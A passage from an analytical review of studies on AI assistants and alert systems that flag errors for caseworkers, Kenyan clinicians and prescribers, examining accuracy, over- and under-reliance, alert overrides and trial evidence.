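These averages combine large gains from right suggestions with large losses from wrong ones. To separate them, Gosciak and colleagues took the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers, and compared how people did on them with a right suggestion, a wrong one or none. They left out the other questions because the models had mostly gone wrong on hard ones, so a comparison across all questions would have mixed the effect of wrong suggestions with the effect of difficulty. They classified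 the questions as easy, medium or hard by how well unaided caseworkers had done.

| Questions | Number | Correct unaided | Correct with wrong suggestion | Correct with right suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 30% | 85% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 54% | 22% | 79% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22% | 13% | 68% | 17% |
| All | 35 | 38% | 19% | 73% | 36% |

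On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to 30%. Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a fall of about two-thirds, though it is closer to 60%. Most caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own gave up the right answer. They clearly relied too much on the suggestions, despite having about four years' experience on average. On hard questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy less because few caseworkers knew the answer anyway, while a right one tripled their accuracy.

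The last column is a calculation from these results. Write *q* for the chatbot's accuracy, *n* for the share of questions people answer correctly unaided, *c* for the share they answer correctly when the suggestion is right, and *w* for the share they answer correctly when it is wrong. With the chatbot, their accuracy is

*q·c + (1 − q)·w*

which exceeds *n* when *q > (n − w)/(c − w)*. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time would therefore help a lot on hard questions but do harm on easy ones. The same probably holds for critics, so software that helps a novice could make an expert worse.

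The figures for easy questions are rough, as they come from only four questions. The researchers classed questions as easy if unaided caseworkers had done well on them. With about 16 unaided answers to a typical question, some will have been labelled easy partly by luck, which exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions. Bad luck on hard questions likewise exaggerates the benefit of right suggestions. Wrong suggestions on easy questions should also be less common in practice. Of the 31 easy questions in the whole study, only these four had a wrong suggestion, partly because the models so rarely got the others wrong.

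### Whether people keep pace with a better chatbot

Caseworkers did better with more accurate chatbots, but they also fell further short of the chatbots' own accuracy. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy | Prediction from constant habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
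| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% | 56% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% | 71% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% | 77% |

Between the first group and the second, average chatbot accuracy rose by 24 percentage points and caseworkers' accuracy by 16. Between the second and the third, the chatbots improved by another 11 points and the caseworkers by only 3. Over the whole test, caseworkers answered about 79% of questions correctly when the suggestion was right and 19% when it was wrong. If those rates were the same for every chatbot, the formula implies that caseworkers' accuracy would rise by about 0.6 points for each point of chatbot accuracy. The resulting predictions, shown in the last column, are all within 3 points of the real results. Some agreement is inevitable because the rates come from the same data, but despite the apparent plateau, there is little sign that caseworkers became more reluctant to follow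 the best chatbots.

Caseworkers also didn't become more willing to accept the chatbot's suggestions. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04). Whether someone accepted a suggestion depended mainly on how often they had accepted earlier ones. This is a bad sign for any plan that relies on people learning from experience when to trust an AI, although caseworkers had little chance to learn from 45 questions without any feedback.

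The caseworkers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct suggestions than by accepting wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right about 85 of 100 questions. At the rates above, caseworkers would still get about 18 of those 85 wrong. On the other 15, the wrong suggestions would make them miss only about 3 that they would have got right unaided. They would score about 70% overall, while someone who followed every suggestion would score 85%.

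Encouraging caseworkers to follow the chatbot more often would therefore raise their average score, but it would also make them accept more of its mistakes. Helping them tell right suggestions from wrong ones would be better. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word, so that caseworkers can check the chatbot's suggestions against it. This resembles the evidence-only help that worked best in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, but Gosciak and colleagues had not yet tested it on caseworkers.

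### A chatbot in daily use

A real chatbot inspired the experiment. Nava PBC, a company that builds software for public services, developed it for caseworkers in Los Angeles. It answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the researchers removed the answer options. Unlike the chatbot in the experiment, Nava's chatbot cites its sources.

*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 messages each, or about one a week. Use declined over time and was highest at sites where staff took an active part in training and their organisation kept encouraging them. When asked whether they would recommend the chatbot, 40% of respondents were enthusiastic. The overall score,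 which subtracts the percentage who were unenthusiastic, was 11, which implies that about 29% were unenthusiastic.

Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that caseworkers who checked clients' eligibility only once or twice a month tended to forget the chatbot existed. Others felt they already knew the answer, worried that its rules were out of date, or preferred official websites. If caseworkers seldom ask for suggestions, the benefit will be smaller than in an experiment where every question comes with one.

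On the other hand, caseworkers may avoid much of the harm if they consult the chatbot only when they don't know the answer. They will then mostly use it for hard questions, where right suggestions help most and wrong ones do the least damage. A critic that comments on every file lacks this protection, because it will sometimes raise false flags about things the reviewer would have got right, where wrong suggestions did the most damage.

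Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40%. This seems to be a relative increase, since the average gain in the experiment was 21 percentage points, or 44% of the unaided score. The estimate comes from the experiment's prepared suggestions, not from the pilot. However, Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a short summary of the evaluation, says that the experiment and the pilot together demonstrate this gain. It also says that the tool reduced the effort of learning the rules, though Chen and colleagues call the evidence on effort promising but inconclusive.

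### From test questions and past claims to live decisions

Both experiments left out parts of the job that could change the results. In Los Angeles, caseworkers couldn't look anything up, though nearly half normally use Google more than once a day. Being able to check a rule should improve their unaided answers and help them catch wrong suggestions, if they have time. They also didn't have to write their own questions for the chatbot, and having to do so would make its answers less useful in practice. They said only about half the test questions resembled their day-to-day work. Finally, 37% failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions carefully, though their results were similar to everyone else's, and busy caseworkers may be no more attentive at work.

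The Colorado claims were real, but nobody sent the new questions to a claimant or an employer. The quality staff could therefore judge which questions looked better, but not which would have produced more useful answers. The trial also covered only people who had quit, not those who had been fired. Magesh and colleagues recommend that later studies measure the number of rounds of questions, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals. There is no evidence yet on whether assistance like this reduces wrong decisions or later reversals.

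States now have a strong financial reason to try true critics in food assistance. From October 2027, a state whose SNAP payment error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits, and for some states that share could exceed a billion dollars a year. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates a critic that compares a caseworker's entries with the documents in the file before the first payment and flags possible errors for an experienced reviewer to check. Without AI, a state could use a statistical model to pick out risky cases and have reviewers search them for errors. In the simulation, that approach costs about seven times as much as combining the same risk scores with AI flags.

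The result depends on assumptions about both the software and the reviewers. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the critic flags 80% of the errors visible in the file and that reviewers correct 80% of the errors it flags, so flags lead to the correction of 64% of visible errors. Another assumption is that 80% of the critic's flags are right. The critic can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. In the combined approach, reviewers don't search flagged cases for other errors, so *u*, the share of unflagged errors they find, is zero in those cases. The cost advantage holds across a wide range of assumptions, but Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that AI's ability to find SNAP errors is largely unproven.

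The simulated reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and dismiss the false ones. Real reviewers may accept some false flags, as the Los Angeles caseworkers accepted wrong suggestions, which would turn correct payments into incorrect ones. A state could test this by showing flags to reviewers for a random half of cases. It could also count the errors that both the critic and the reviewer missed, because federal rules already require states to re-examine a random sample of SNAP cases in depth every month, including new interviews with the households.

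## Primary care in Kenya: the AI Consult trials

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI critic called AI Consult during ordinary work. The tool reads a clinician's notes while the patient is still in the clinic and flags possible mistakes. Penda randomly chose which staff would see the flags. In one large study, doctors who read the notes afterwards found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool. In a second study, researchers followed the patients and detected no benefit.

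Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. They diagnose and treat conditions from coughs to chest pain, often without a senior colleague to ask. AI Consult checks their own work, as Insight does for SSA's decision writers, so they can still ask the patient another question or change a prescription when it flags a problem.

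### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda's electronic record has separate fields for the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinician finishes a field and moves on, the system sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

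- Green means no concern, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

Clinicians must acknowledge a red flag but don't have to follow it. If they change the entry, the model checks it again and may return a different colour.

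*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how much depended on timing and thresholds. Penda first considered checking notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red flags for real gaps in the patient's history that clinicians could have filled only by changing how they took notes. Penda relaxed that threshold to avoid alert fatigue, but kept red flags for missing vital signs such as temperature.

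An earlier version, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied its use through system records and staff interviews in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. The preprint reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, and warns that overconfident clinicians may not ask for advice when they need it. In Los Angeles, asking only when unsure probably protected caseworkers from some bad suggestions. But people who ask only when unsure get no help with mistakes they don't suspect, which are the main ones a critic is meant to catch.

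In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. The doctors judged 7.8% of the model's responses potentially harmful. Some errors came from local shorthand. For example, the model read "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

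Harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases (58%), while clinicians acted on beneficial advice, by reducing a risk in their original notes, only 22% of the time. The study concludes that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. But part of the gap may come from clinicians leaving their notes unchanged, which they did in 62% of visits. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases of harmful advice, most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who ignored the model completely would therefore appear to have followed this kind of harmful advice and rejected the beneficial advice.

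### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda introduced the background version in January 2025 and gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April, although the totals for their two groups add up to 39,579. For the other clinicians, the software recorded the flags it would have raised but didn't show them.

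A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know that the study was about an AI tool or which clinicians had it. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period, from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
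| History | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These are relative reductions. The paper's figures imply that in the main period, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%, so the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The error rates are high partly because the doctors also marked clinicians down for problems such as missing advice to the patient, many of which would do little harm.

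Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. With one treatment error prevented per 14 visits, that is about 48 extra minutes for each one, though the tool also prevented other errors in that time. The extra time was concentrated in visits where the software ran many checks.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors on the panel and helped to analyse and report the results. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much this could have biased the findings. A more serious weakness is that the doctors could judge only what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer looks careless to someone reading the notes. If the tool prompts the clinician to record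 it, the rating improves even though the patient's care is the same.

### Coaching clinicians who ignored red flags

At first, 35 to 40% of visits ended with at least one red flag unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the flags. Requiring clinicians to acknowledge a warning had therefore done little to make them act on it. Penda reviewed the red flags and found them generally good.

Some of the causes were practical. The software had slowed down as more people used it, so its feedback often came late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda sped up the software until it responded in under three seconds on average, and asked clinicians to write notes during the visit.

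From March, Penda also had a respected colleague at each clinic explain how to use the tool and give weekly feedback. Managers told clinicians how often their visits ended in red and which decile that put them in among their peers, which surprised many of them. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%.

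This is good evidence that an organisation can get people to act on flags they had been ignoring. It is weaker evidence that coaching works, because the coaching, the faster software and growing familiarity with the tool all came at about the same time. Every clinician with the tool was also in the coached group. Penda could have isolated the effect of coaching by giving it to only a random half of them. Despite the coaching, the clinicians who left the most red flags unresolved improved only at first, then slipped back towards the end.

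Clinicians ranked by unresolved red flags can improve their ranking by clearing a flag, whether they change the treatment or only the note. They also have a reason to accept false flags, since correctly overriding one counts against them. The study doesn't report how often they accepted false flags. A fairer ranking would leave out flags that a senior doctor agreed the clinician was right to override.

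Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer of the mistakes it flags. The share of their visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the rate for other clinicians stayed between 45 and 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. The decline also appeared in the history fields, which clinicians complete early in a visit, so earlier flags in the same visit can't fully explain it.

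Clinicians could have learned better medicine, or learned which phrases pass the software's checks. The doctors' ratings suggest that at least some of the improvement was real, or at any rate that human reviewers could see it too. But the drop in treatment errors was larger, at 19 to 22%, when OpenAI's own models rated the notes. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had adapted their notes to a similar model.

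### Errors in visits that ended green

Because the doctors rated visits of every colour, the study also shows how often errors remained when AI Consult had no concerns left.

| Share of visits with an error | Ended green | Ended yellow | Ended red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

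The colours give clinicians useful information about history, diagnosis and treatment, but almost none about tests. The doctors still found a diagnostic error in a fifth of the visits that ended green for diagnosis, and a treatment error in a third of those that ended green for treatment.

The widths of the paper's confidence intervals give a rough estimate of how many visits ended in each colour. On that estimate, about 28% of the remaining diagnostic errors and 11% of the remaining treatment errors were in green visits. More than half of each kind were in yellow visits, where clinicians could ignore the bell. So the software gave at least a mild warning in most visits with errors, although the warning may have been about something other than the error the doctors found.

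The doctors often disagreed, which makes all these rates uncertain. In about a quarter of cases, two doctors rated the same visit. Their agreement on whether there was an error, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. If a third of visits contain a diagnostic error, a score of 0.23 means that two doctors agree about 66% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. When one doctor finds an error, the other also finds one just under half the time.

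Some of the errors in green visits are therefore one doctor's opinion. Random disagreement also makes the difference between colours look smaller, so the software may separate good visits from bad ones better than the table suggests. But neither the doctors nor the software could detect a mistake that left no trace in the notes, such as a symptom the clinician never asked about.

The table combines clinicians who saw the colours with those who didn't. It shows what the software missed, but not whether a green tick made clinicians search less carefully. Korom and colleagues could check this with their existing data by comparing the two groups' later error rates on visits where the first check of a field was green. If clinicians relied too much on the tick, those with the tool would make more errors on these visits.

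### Deaths and other safety reports

Penda's staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about other patients. Penda's quality team then examined the flags for each visit.

In three of the seven cases with the tool, AI Consult gave a warning that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had followed it. One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. The software raised several red flags recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red flags did not always appear properly early in the first month, when this happened.

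In three more of the seven, the software failed to suggest a safer course. A child was wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, a woman in early pregnancy received a medicine she should not have had, and a clinician overlooked a positive test for a stomach infection. The notes in the seventh case lacked the information the software needed.

Three of the five cases among patients whose clinicians didn't have the tool had relevant red flags that nobody could see. In one of these, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable, and found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

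These cases show how a critic might save a life, but they are weak evidence of how often it would. About 40% of all visits without the tool ended with a red flag, so we would expect two of five bad outcomes to have one even if the flags were unrelated to the outcomes. Penda's team judged that the flags were relevant, but it already knew what had happened to the patients.

### The trial that followed patients

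In a second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes at all 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome, treatment failure, included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family doctors decided which events counted as treatment failure without knowing which group each patient was in.

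| Outcome | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) |
| Patients with fever who got antibiotics | 79% | 76% |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Median patient satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

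None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. For treatment failure, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjusted result favours the tool even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it; at Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics rather than between clinicians with and without the tool. Adjusting for clinic and clinician is therefore sensible, but any suggestion of a benefit depends on that adjustment.

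The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their earlier collaborators at Penda had found only a 13% drop in treatment errors. Under the trial's assumptions about variation between clinicians, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients.

The trial could also have hidden a benefit because many clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult already and may have learned from it. It began four days after the previous study ended, at almost the same clinics. Researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. Those are tiny shares of the patients enrolled, but each group had only roughly 100 failures, so the missing patients add uncertainty in either direction.

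### How clinicians responded to red flags in the trial

Six experienced Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 responses in which the software had raised a red flag. They rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't quite measure precision, because advice can be safe and appropriate even if the clinician's original plan was fine.

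Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors judged 716 of the 1,000 responses (71.6%) unjustified. Even if every complete refusal was unjustified, at least 484 of those 716 responses (68%) came from clinicians who had followed the advice fully or in part. These clinicians seem to have often done some of what the advice recommended but left out something the doctors considered important.

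An evaluation that counts any change as acceptance would miss this problem. In the formula for when a critic helps, the share of flagged errors that people correct (*a*) could be as low as 0.2 or nearly 0.8, depending on how much partial compliance achieves. The doctors who judged the clinicians' responses could also see the AI's advice and had no patient waiting, both of which could have made them stricter.

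The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas clinicians in the earlier study were coached and ranked. That may be one reason so few clinicians in the trial followed the advice fully, though the two studies measured compliance differently.

Doctors also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The University of Birmingham, which was involved in the research, titled its summary *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. That title describes this secondary finding rather than the main result.

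OpenAI was less involved financially in the trial. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. Their financial interest is more of a concern for the favourable ratings than for the main outcome, because it would not explain the failure to find a benefit.

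### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician does. Doctors found treatment errors in about half of Penda's visits, but only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. If every failure came from a visit with a treatment error, and the errors AI Consult prevents were as dangerous as the rest, a 13% drop in errors would reduce failures from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. Detecting that reduction would take roughly 130,000 patients. Both studies are therefore compatible with a small but worthwhile benefit.

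The other possibility is that the notes improved more than the care, and the trial provides some evidence for this. Clinicians with the tool received better ratings for their diagnoses and treatment plans, but they were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever or to diagnose high blood pressure. These comparisons involved few patients or uncommon diagnoses, so they could easily miss a modest improvement. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model, which is one sign that prescribing did change. But the researchers added that analysis after the trial, and it was one of several comparisons between types of medicine.

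A Nigerian experiment tested the gap between notes and care directly. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers at two clinics examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. The workers then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic separately examined and treated each patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

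The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But doctors who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the revised plans, they found slightly fewer missing medicines and care instructions, but slightly more useless tests.

Academic doctors who saw only the written records found a larger improvement than the clinic's doctors did. They reviewed 59 patients and found errors in 63% of the original plans. After the feedback, the error rate was 16 percentage points lower. For the same patients, the clinic's doctors found a drop of only 4 points, which could have been chance. The researchers had chosen these patients because the clinic's doctor had found the original plan especially harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the gap may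 differ for other patients. But it shows that doctors who read notes and doctors who examine patients can reach different conclusions about the same tool.

The academic doctors were not necessarily fooled. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic doctors valued this care more than the clinic's doctors did, perhaps because they gave greater weight to future strokes and heart attacks. The clinic's doctors may have doubted that the patients would keep up the treatment, or thought it had little to do with the reason for the visit.

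Laboratory tests provided a more objective check for three common conditions. After the feedback, health workers added 42 tests for anaemia and urinary infections, two of which were positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. The other patient did have malaria. In that case, the model had advised the worker to make sure that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker misread the advice and made the plan worse by removing the test and keeping the medicine.

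Health workers also did little to filter the advice. Abaluck and colleagues used a second language model to classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the one made by the clinic's doctor. Workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would bring it closer and 34% of those that would move it further away. The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard, but workers accepted the two kinds at such similar rates that most of the quality control has to come from the model.

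The model's advice was mixed partly because it had only the health worker's notes. Written test cases usually contain all the relevant facts, and models do well on them. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a comparison in Rwanda where models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the doctor's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its advice about tests improved. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's, so incomplete notes were only part of the problem. Today's models are much better than those in the Kenyan and Nigerian studies, but they can't use unrecorded symptoms either.

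Patient outcomes can mislead too. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suggest that people look elsewhere when they don't get the medicine they expected. If a critic persuades clinicians to withhold unnecessary antibiotics, some patients may come back or go to another clinic, and an outcome based partly on return visits could make better care look worse. Two weeks is also too short to see any benefit from treating high blood pressure.

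A larger trial could combine the strengths of these studies. An independent doctor could examine a random sample of patients soon after their visit, without knowing whether the clinician had the tool, and order tests for a few common conditions. This would show whether the clinician had missed something that was never recorded in the notes. Researchers could also remeasure blood pressure after a year in patients who had high readings, which would require far fewer people than a trial measuring strokes or deaths.

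## Prescribing alerts: overridden warnings and missed errors

When a doctor orders a medicine electronically, the prescribing system checks the order against the patient's record and warns of possible problems, such as a dangerous interaction between two medicines, an allergy, or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can usually cancel the order or override the alert and prescribe the medicine anyway. Most of these systems apply fixed rules and are far simpler than AI Consult, but like AI Consult, they flag a possible mistake while the doctor can still correct it.

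Prescribing alerts probably provide the longest record of experts receiving automated flags in bulk. According to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, individual hospitals were building and testing their own systems in the 1990s. A 2009 law then paid American hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records, and interaction and allergy checks later became a condition of payment. Between 2013 and 2014, the share of hospitals with certified records rose from 59% to 97%. Most hospitals now use commercial alerts, which are less tailored to their patients than the early in-house ones were.

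### How often prescribers override alerts

Prescribers override most alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies of drug interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%, ranging from 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found rates from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies of many kinds of alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that rates have stayed high for 20 years and that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018)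 observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in England overriding 69% of 199 alerts.

Experts who re-examine overrides often agree with the prescriber, but how often depends heavily on the type of alert. Nanji and colleagues ran two large American studies, one of outpatients and one at a teaching hospital, in which clinicians judged whether overrides were appropriate. Poly and colleagues report the results of both.

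| Type of alert | Outpatients: overridden | Of those, appropriate | Hospital: overridden | Of those, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 82% | 97% |
| Duplicate medicine | 29% | 82% | 52% | 98% |
| Interaction | 60% | 12% | 68% | 62% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | – | – |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | – | – |

Overriding an allergy alert is usually reasonable, often because the patient has already taken the medicine without a reaction. Findings on overrides of interaction alerts are much less consistent. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care in the same three years as the outpatient study, and prescribers overrode 60% of interaction alerts in both. But its reviewers judged 68% of a sample of overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the outpatient study. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so we might have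 expected reviewers to judge fewer of their overrides appropriate.

Reviewers within each study usually agreed closely, so much of the variation between studies probably comes from the standards each team adopted, though the alerts also differed.

The choice of standard strongly affects estimates of *a*, the share of correct flags that people act on. Suppose prescribers receive 100 interaction alerts and accept 40, all of them correct. If 12% of the 60 overrides are appropriate, prescribers wrongly dismissed about 53 correct alerts, so *a* is 43%. If 68% are appropriate, they wrongly dismissed about 19, and *a* is 68%. Both values of *a* would be lower if some of the accepted alerts were wrong.

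### Telling good judgement from inattention

A doctor who overrides 92% of alerts may be careless or may be getting mostly useless alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* therefore assesses the alert and the doctor's response separately. The system it examined raised alerts on 10.5% of 374,133 medication orders. The researchers reviewed 382 of the alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had picked medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of clinically relevant alerts across all medicines is probably higher.

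At that level of precision, a doctor who made no mistakes would override 93% of alerts. Another doctor could reach the same rate by overriding alerts at random. Out of 1,000 alerts, 73 of them relevant, the first doctor would act on all 73 relevant alerts and the second on about 5 of them. The share of overrides that were appropriate would still be similar, at 100% for the first doctor and 93% for the second, because so few alerts are relevant. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often doctors override relevant alerts.

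The same study shows that doctors can accept false flags even when they override most of them. Doctors did not override 182 of the 382 alerts. At most 28 of those 182 could have been relevant, so doctors accepted at least 154 irrelevant alerts.

Many studies judge overrides by comparing the prescriber's stated reason with guidelines and the patient's chart. The most common reasons are that the prescriber will monitor the patient, or that the patient has tolerated the medicine before. A doctor who selects "will monitor" may have taken the alert seriously and ordered extra blood tests, or may just want to close the window. The system records an override either way. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that such reasons give little insight into alert fatigue. Checking whether the monitoring took place would be more informative.

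Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed also examined what happened to patients, and all five reported more harm from medicines after inappropriate overrides. Some of that difference may arise because sicker patients need riskier combinations of medicines, but the findings are a reason not to dismiss all overrides as harmless.

### Too many alerts, or the same ones too often

Ancker and colleagues tested whether alert fatigue comes from overload or desensitisation, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 326,203 drug alerts about interactions and allergies, and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. The clearest findings concern reminders because clinicians accepted fewer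 than 1% of drug alerts, and that rate had little room to fall.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of repeats. Repeats were reminders that the clinician had already seen about the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although it would be expected to if clinicians were becoming desensitised. Ancker and colleagues suggest cutting repeats, which made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts.

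However, causation could partly run the other way. A reminder about an overdue vaccine tends to come back if the clinician ignores it, so clinicians who ignore more reminders will receive more in total, and more repeats, even if neither number affects their behaviour. A hospital could test this by suppressing repeats for a random half of its clinicians.

Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the override rate. They also cite evidence of desensitisation from a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Timing may also matter. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened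 a patient's chart for another reason.

### What students did when the alerts were wrong

Unlike studies of overrides, the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues can show what happens to the errors the software misses, because the researchers planted the errors.

Each of the 120 medical students prescribed a list of medicines in nine cases, each containing one planted error. Three cases had no alerts, three had correct alerts, and three had wrong alerts, in which the software missed the error and flagged a safe medicine instead. The researchers randomly assigned the cases to these conditions. A pharmacist rated one error potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. When an alert appeared, the student could drop the medicine or override the alert and give a reason.

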